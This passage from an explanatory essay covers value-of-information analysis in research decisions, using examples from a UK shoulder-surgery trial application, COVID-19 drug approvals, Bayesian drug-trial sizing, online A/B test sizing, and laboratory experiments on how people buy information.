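A British grant application shows how much such choices matter. About 9,000 people a year in the UK have surgery for torn shoulder tendons. The proposed trial would compare standard rehabilitation with an early programme that patients direct themselves. Glynn, Gc and colleagues, in *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*, valued the trial using a pain and disability score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst).

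A pilot study had found that the new programme lowered the score by 5.5 points, but its 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.8 to an increase of 8.7. Glynn and colleagues treated this interval as a normal distribution for the true effect, which gives a 22 per cent chance that the new programme is worse. On current evidence, the health service should use the new programme. They estimated the expected harm from this choice being wrong at 8,584 points a year across all patients, or slightly less than one point each. This is the expected value of perfect information. Over 20 years, discounted at 3.5 per cent a year, it comes to 123,467 points, but the trial would take 4.5 years to report, and only 87,727 of those points fall after that. The trial would cost about £1.8 million, or £21 for each point avoided.

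The price of £21 a point is a lower limit because it assumes that the trial would settle the question completely. If the trial measured the difference between the programmes with a standard error of 3 points, its EVSI would be about 83 per cent of the value of perfect information, and the price would rise to about £25 a point. The time horizon matters more. The applicants had no evidence about how quickly shoulder rehabilitation changes and assumed 20 years. If the results remained useful for only 10 years from the start, the benefit would fall to about 36,700 points and the price would rise to £49 a point.

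The choice of prior makes little difference to the value of perfect information here. Reading the pilot's confidence interval as a distribution for the effect amounts to using a flat prior. A more sceptical person might start with a prior centred on no difference, with the same weight as the pilot. They would expect the new programme to lower the score by only 2.75 points. They would be less uncertain about the effect but closer to indifference between the programmes, and perfect information would still be worth about 0.95 points per patient.

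The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funded the trial. This shows that a research team can fit such an analysis into an application, but not that the analysis influenced the funding decision. Even with a price per point, someone still has to decide whether it is worth paying, by judging what one point on a shoulder score is worth compared with, say, fewer heart attacks.

### Checking the method against hindsight

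A study of the COVID-19 pandemic comes closer to a test. In *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*, Dijk, Krijkamp and colleagues (2024) compared what three approaches would have recommended on antibody drugs for patients in hospital with COVID-19, at each point as evidence appeared between September 2020 and December 2021. The first was what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) actually did, which included issuing an emergency authorisation for one of the drugs, tocilizumab, in June 2021. The second pooled the trials to date and approved the drugs once the fall in deaths was statistically significant. The third chose the option with the highest expected value and used the EVSI to decide whether to run another trial and how large it should be. By the end, the pooled trials covered 10,031 patients and showed a relative risk of death of 0.90, with a 95 per cent interval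 of 0.82 to 0.98.

Dijk and colleagues measured each approach's losses against the best decisions in hindsight, valuing a QALY at 100,000 dollars. Waiting for statistical significance led to the largest losses. The losses reached 16 billion dollars under the FDA's policy and 2 billion under the value-of-information approach.

The comparison favours the method under test because the hindsight benchmark comes from the same decision model and the same kind of calculation. For everything except the drugs' effects and the number of patients, the model also used the best evidence available in December 2021, which an analyst in 2020 would not have had. The losses are expected losses within a model. They support a reasonable case against waiting for significance during an emergency, but they do not measure how many lives a different policy would have saved.

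### Who uses it

Few organisations require these calculations. *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, by Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, examined how health agencies assess new treatments in Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway, and found that only the Netherlands required the analysis as of October 2024. *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?*, a 2020 editorial on the task force reports, noted that research funders did not routinely use quantitative methods, despite pilot projects in Britain and the United States. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a 2026 systematic review, found only three published analyses, although these treatments are very expensive and there is little evidence about them. None of these sources counts the decisions that an analysis changed, which would be better evidence of its influence.

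Fenwick and colleagues partly blamed the slow computation and a belief that the results were hard to interpret. Faster methods have removed much of the computing problem, but someone still has to build and check a model of the disease, and funders have fixed deadlines. Glynn and colleagues designed their method for that situation. It needs nine pieces of information, such as the expected effect, the number of patients and the cost of the trial, and applicants already supply most of them.

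### Drug trials sized by the harm of each mistake

The calculation can also set the size of a trial. A conventional drug trial limits the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5 per cent and is large enough to detect a worthwhile effect 80 or 90 per cent of the time, whether the disease is mild or fatal. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) chose the trial size and the approval threshold together to minimise expected harm to patients. The figures here come from a working paper with the same title by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

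They assumed that a drug either has side effects but no benefit, or has an effect of one eighth of a standard deviation, and that the two cases are equally likely. If the drug is useless, each patient who takes it, during the trial or after a mistaken approval, suffers a harm of 0.07. If the drug works but the regulator rejects it, each patient who misses out suffers a harm equal to the severity of the disease, from 0 to 1. Each additional patient in the trial also delays a good drug, and they set the harm from delay at 4 per cent of the whole burden of the disease for each thousand patients per arm. They took the severity of 25 leading causes of death in the United States from official data on deaths and disability.

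| Disease or design | Severity | Patients per arm | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of approving an effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 98.7% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |
| Conventional design | any | 1,345 | 2.5% | 90.0% |

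A trial for pancreatic cancer should be smaller than the conventional one and require much weaker evidence to approve the drug, since these patients lose far more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one. But 22 of the 25 trials should be larger than the conventional one, because rejecting a good drug for millions of patients does enough harm to justify enrolling a few hundred more people. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that the conventional design would be ideal for a disease that affects about 17,500 people and has a severity of 0.02, less than half that of prostate cancer.

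Their formula gives the recommended trial for pancreatic cancer a total expected harm of about 690, in units roughly equal to one death, compared with about 1,300 for the conventional trial. Both totals depend on the assumptions. If only one candidate drug in ten worked, a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size should accept a useless drug 8 to 9 per cent of the time, instead of 28 per cent. That is still more than three times the conventional limit, so the advice would still be to loosen it. A revised version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. None of these figures comes from observing patients under the two kinds of trial.

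Critics object to priors like the even odds on the drug's working. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, find the Bayesian approach to trial size compelling when there is a credible prior, but say that Bayesians have struggled to give guidance on choosing one. They use Wald's theory instead, and look for a trial large enough to keep the average shortfall from the best treatment below some small amount, ε, in every state. Suppose two treatments have normal outcomes with the same standard deviation, and doctors will adopt whichever does better in the trial. The worst average shortfall is then about 0.17 × √(2/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of patients per arm. A trial with 578 patients per arm keeps this below a hundredth of a standard deviation. This method needs no prior, but the regulator has to choose ε, and the trial size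 no longer depends on how many patients have the disease.

### Tests on customers

Companies that sell online run a simpler version of the same trial. An email service may test two subject lines on 8,910 addresses each, from a list of 59,404, then use the more successful one for everybody else. The terminal act is choosing the subject line for the rest of the list, and the main drawback of gathering the evidence is that half of the people in the test get the worse version.

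Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, derive the test size that maximises expected profit. Let N be the number of customers, s the standard deviation of one customer's response, and σ the standard deviation of the prior for each version's mean response. With k = (s/σ)², the best size for each group is

n = √(kN/4 + (3k/4)²) − 3k/4

The calculated sample size grows roughly as the square root of the number of customers, N. The conventional formula ignores N, so it can give a sample size larger than the company's total number of customers.

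Feit and Berman estimated their priors from past data on 2,101 website tests, 5 online advertising experiments and 30 catalogue mailings. The conventional sample sizes in the table are for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level.

| Test | Customers | Conventional size per group | Profit-maximising size per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two web pages | 100,000 | 18,468 | 2,284 |
| Advertising or none | 1,000,000 | 4,782,433 | 11,391 |
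| Catalogue or none | 100,000 | 7,822 and 15,996 | 588 and 1,884 |

For the web pages, the smaller test has an expected total of 69,536 clicks, compared with 69,060 for the larger, conventional test and 68,000 for choosing a page at random. The smaller test picks the worse page 10 per cent of the time, against 3.6 per cent for the conventional test. But pages that differ greatly are hard to confuse, so when the smaller test picks the worse page, that page's click rate is on average only about 0.8 of a percentage point lower than the better page's. In the catalogue example, expected sales are 3.46 million dollars with the smaller test and 3.29 million with the conventional one.

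A company can do slightly better by replacing the single test with Thompson sampling, in which a website updates its probabilities as visitors arrive and chooses which page to show each visitor, giving each page a chance equal to its current probability of being the best. This method has an expected total of 69,672 clicks, only 136 more than the single test, and it is harder to run.

Feit and Berman calculated these gains and did not observe them in practice. They used the same priors that set the test sizes, so the calculation necessarily favours the size it recommends. The advice for the website still works well when the prior is wrong. If the pages differed only half as much as past tests suggest, a test of 2,284 would lose about 22 clicks compared with the best size, but would still beat the conventional test by more than 150. The advertising example is less well supported, because its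 prior relies on five experiments by one advertiser and on the assumption that advertising just covers its cost on average. A platform could measure the gain directly by randomly assigning hundreds of campaigns to one test size or the other and comparing their profits.

The smaller test is also designed only to help the company choose which page to use now, on the assumption that a mistaken switch between two equally good pages is harmless. That assumption is reasonable if switching is free, but a company that wants to learn about design for later use may need the larger test, for the reasons that led Tukey to distinguish conclusions from decisions.

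### How people buy information without a calculation

If people's intuitions about evidence were close to the calculated values, the calculation would add little. Experimenters can check this in the laboratory because they set the probabilities and so know what each signal is worth.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people could buy card draws as signals about an unknown state. Each signal was right with a stated probability p. At the price charged, a signal was worth buying only if it would move a Bayesian's probability from one half to at least 0.57. Yet a majority bought at least one signal both when p was 0.55 and when it was 0.525. When p was 0.73, the best choice was to buy three signals, but 81 per cent bought fewer.

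People made the same kind of error in interpreting signals. They changed their opinions too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence, so they may have bought the wrong amounts because they misjudged how informative the signals would be. Curiosity may explain some purchases of weak signals, since people may enjoy seeing a card even when it is no use to them, but it cannot explain why most people bought at most one strong signal.

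The calculated values can also be hard to guess. *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2020) sets out what a Bayesian would pay in an experiment where a person holds one signal about which of two states is true and can buy more before guessing. Buying one more is worth nothing. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two states are equally likely, so switching the guess doesn't help. But if each signal is right 70 per cent of the time, buying two more raises the chance of a correct guess from 70 to 78 per cent. Someone who judged the signals one at a time would stop too early, like the firm that judged a trial by its first batch.

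In these experiments the stakes are small and the experimenter supplies the probabilities, whereas a manager has to judge how reliable a market test is. The results are good evidence that people judge the value of information poorly by intuition alone, even under easy conditions. The experiments do not test whether people make better decisions about buying information when they see its calculated value, which Raiffa and Schlaifer's method provides.
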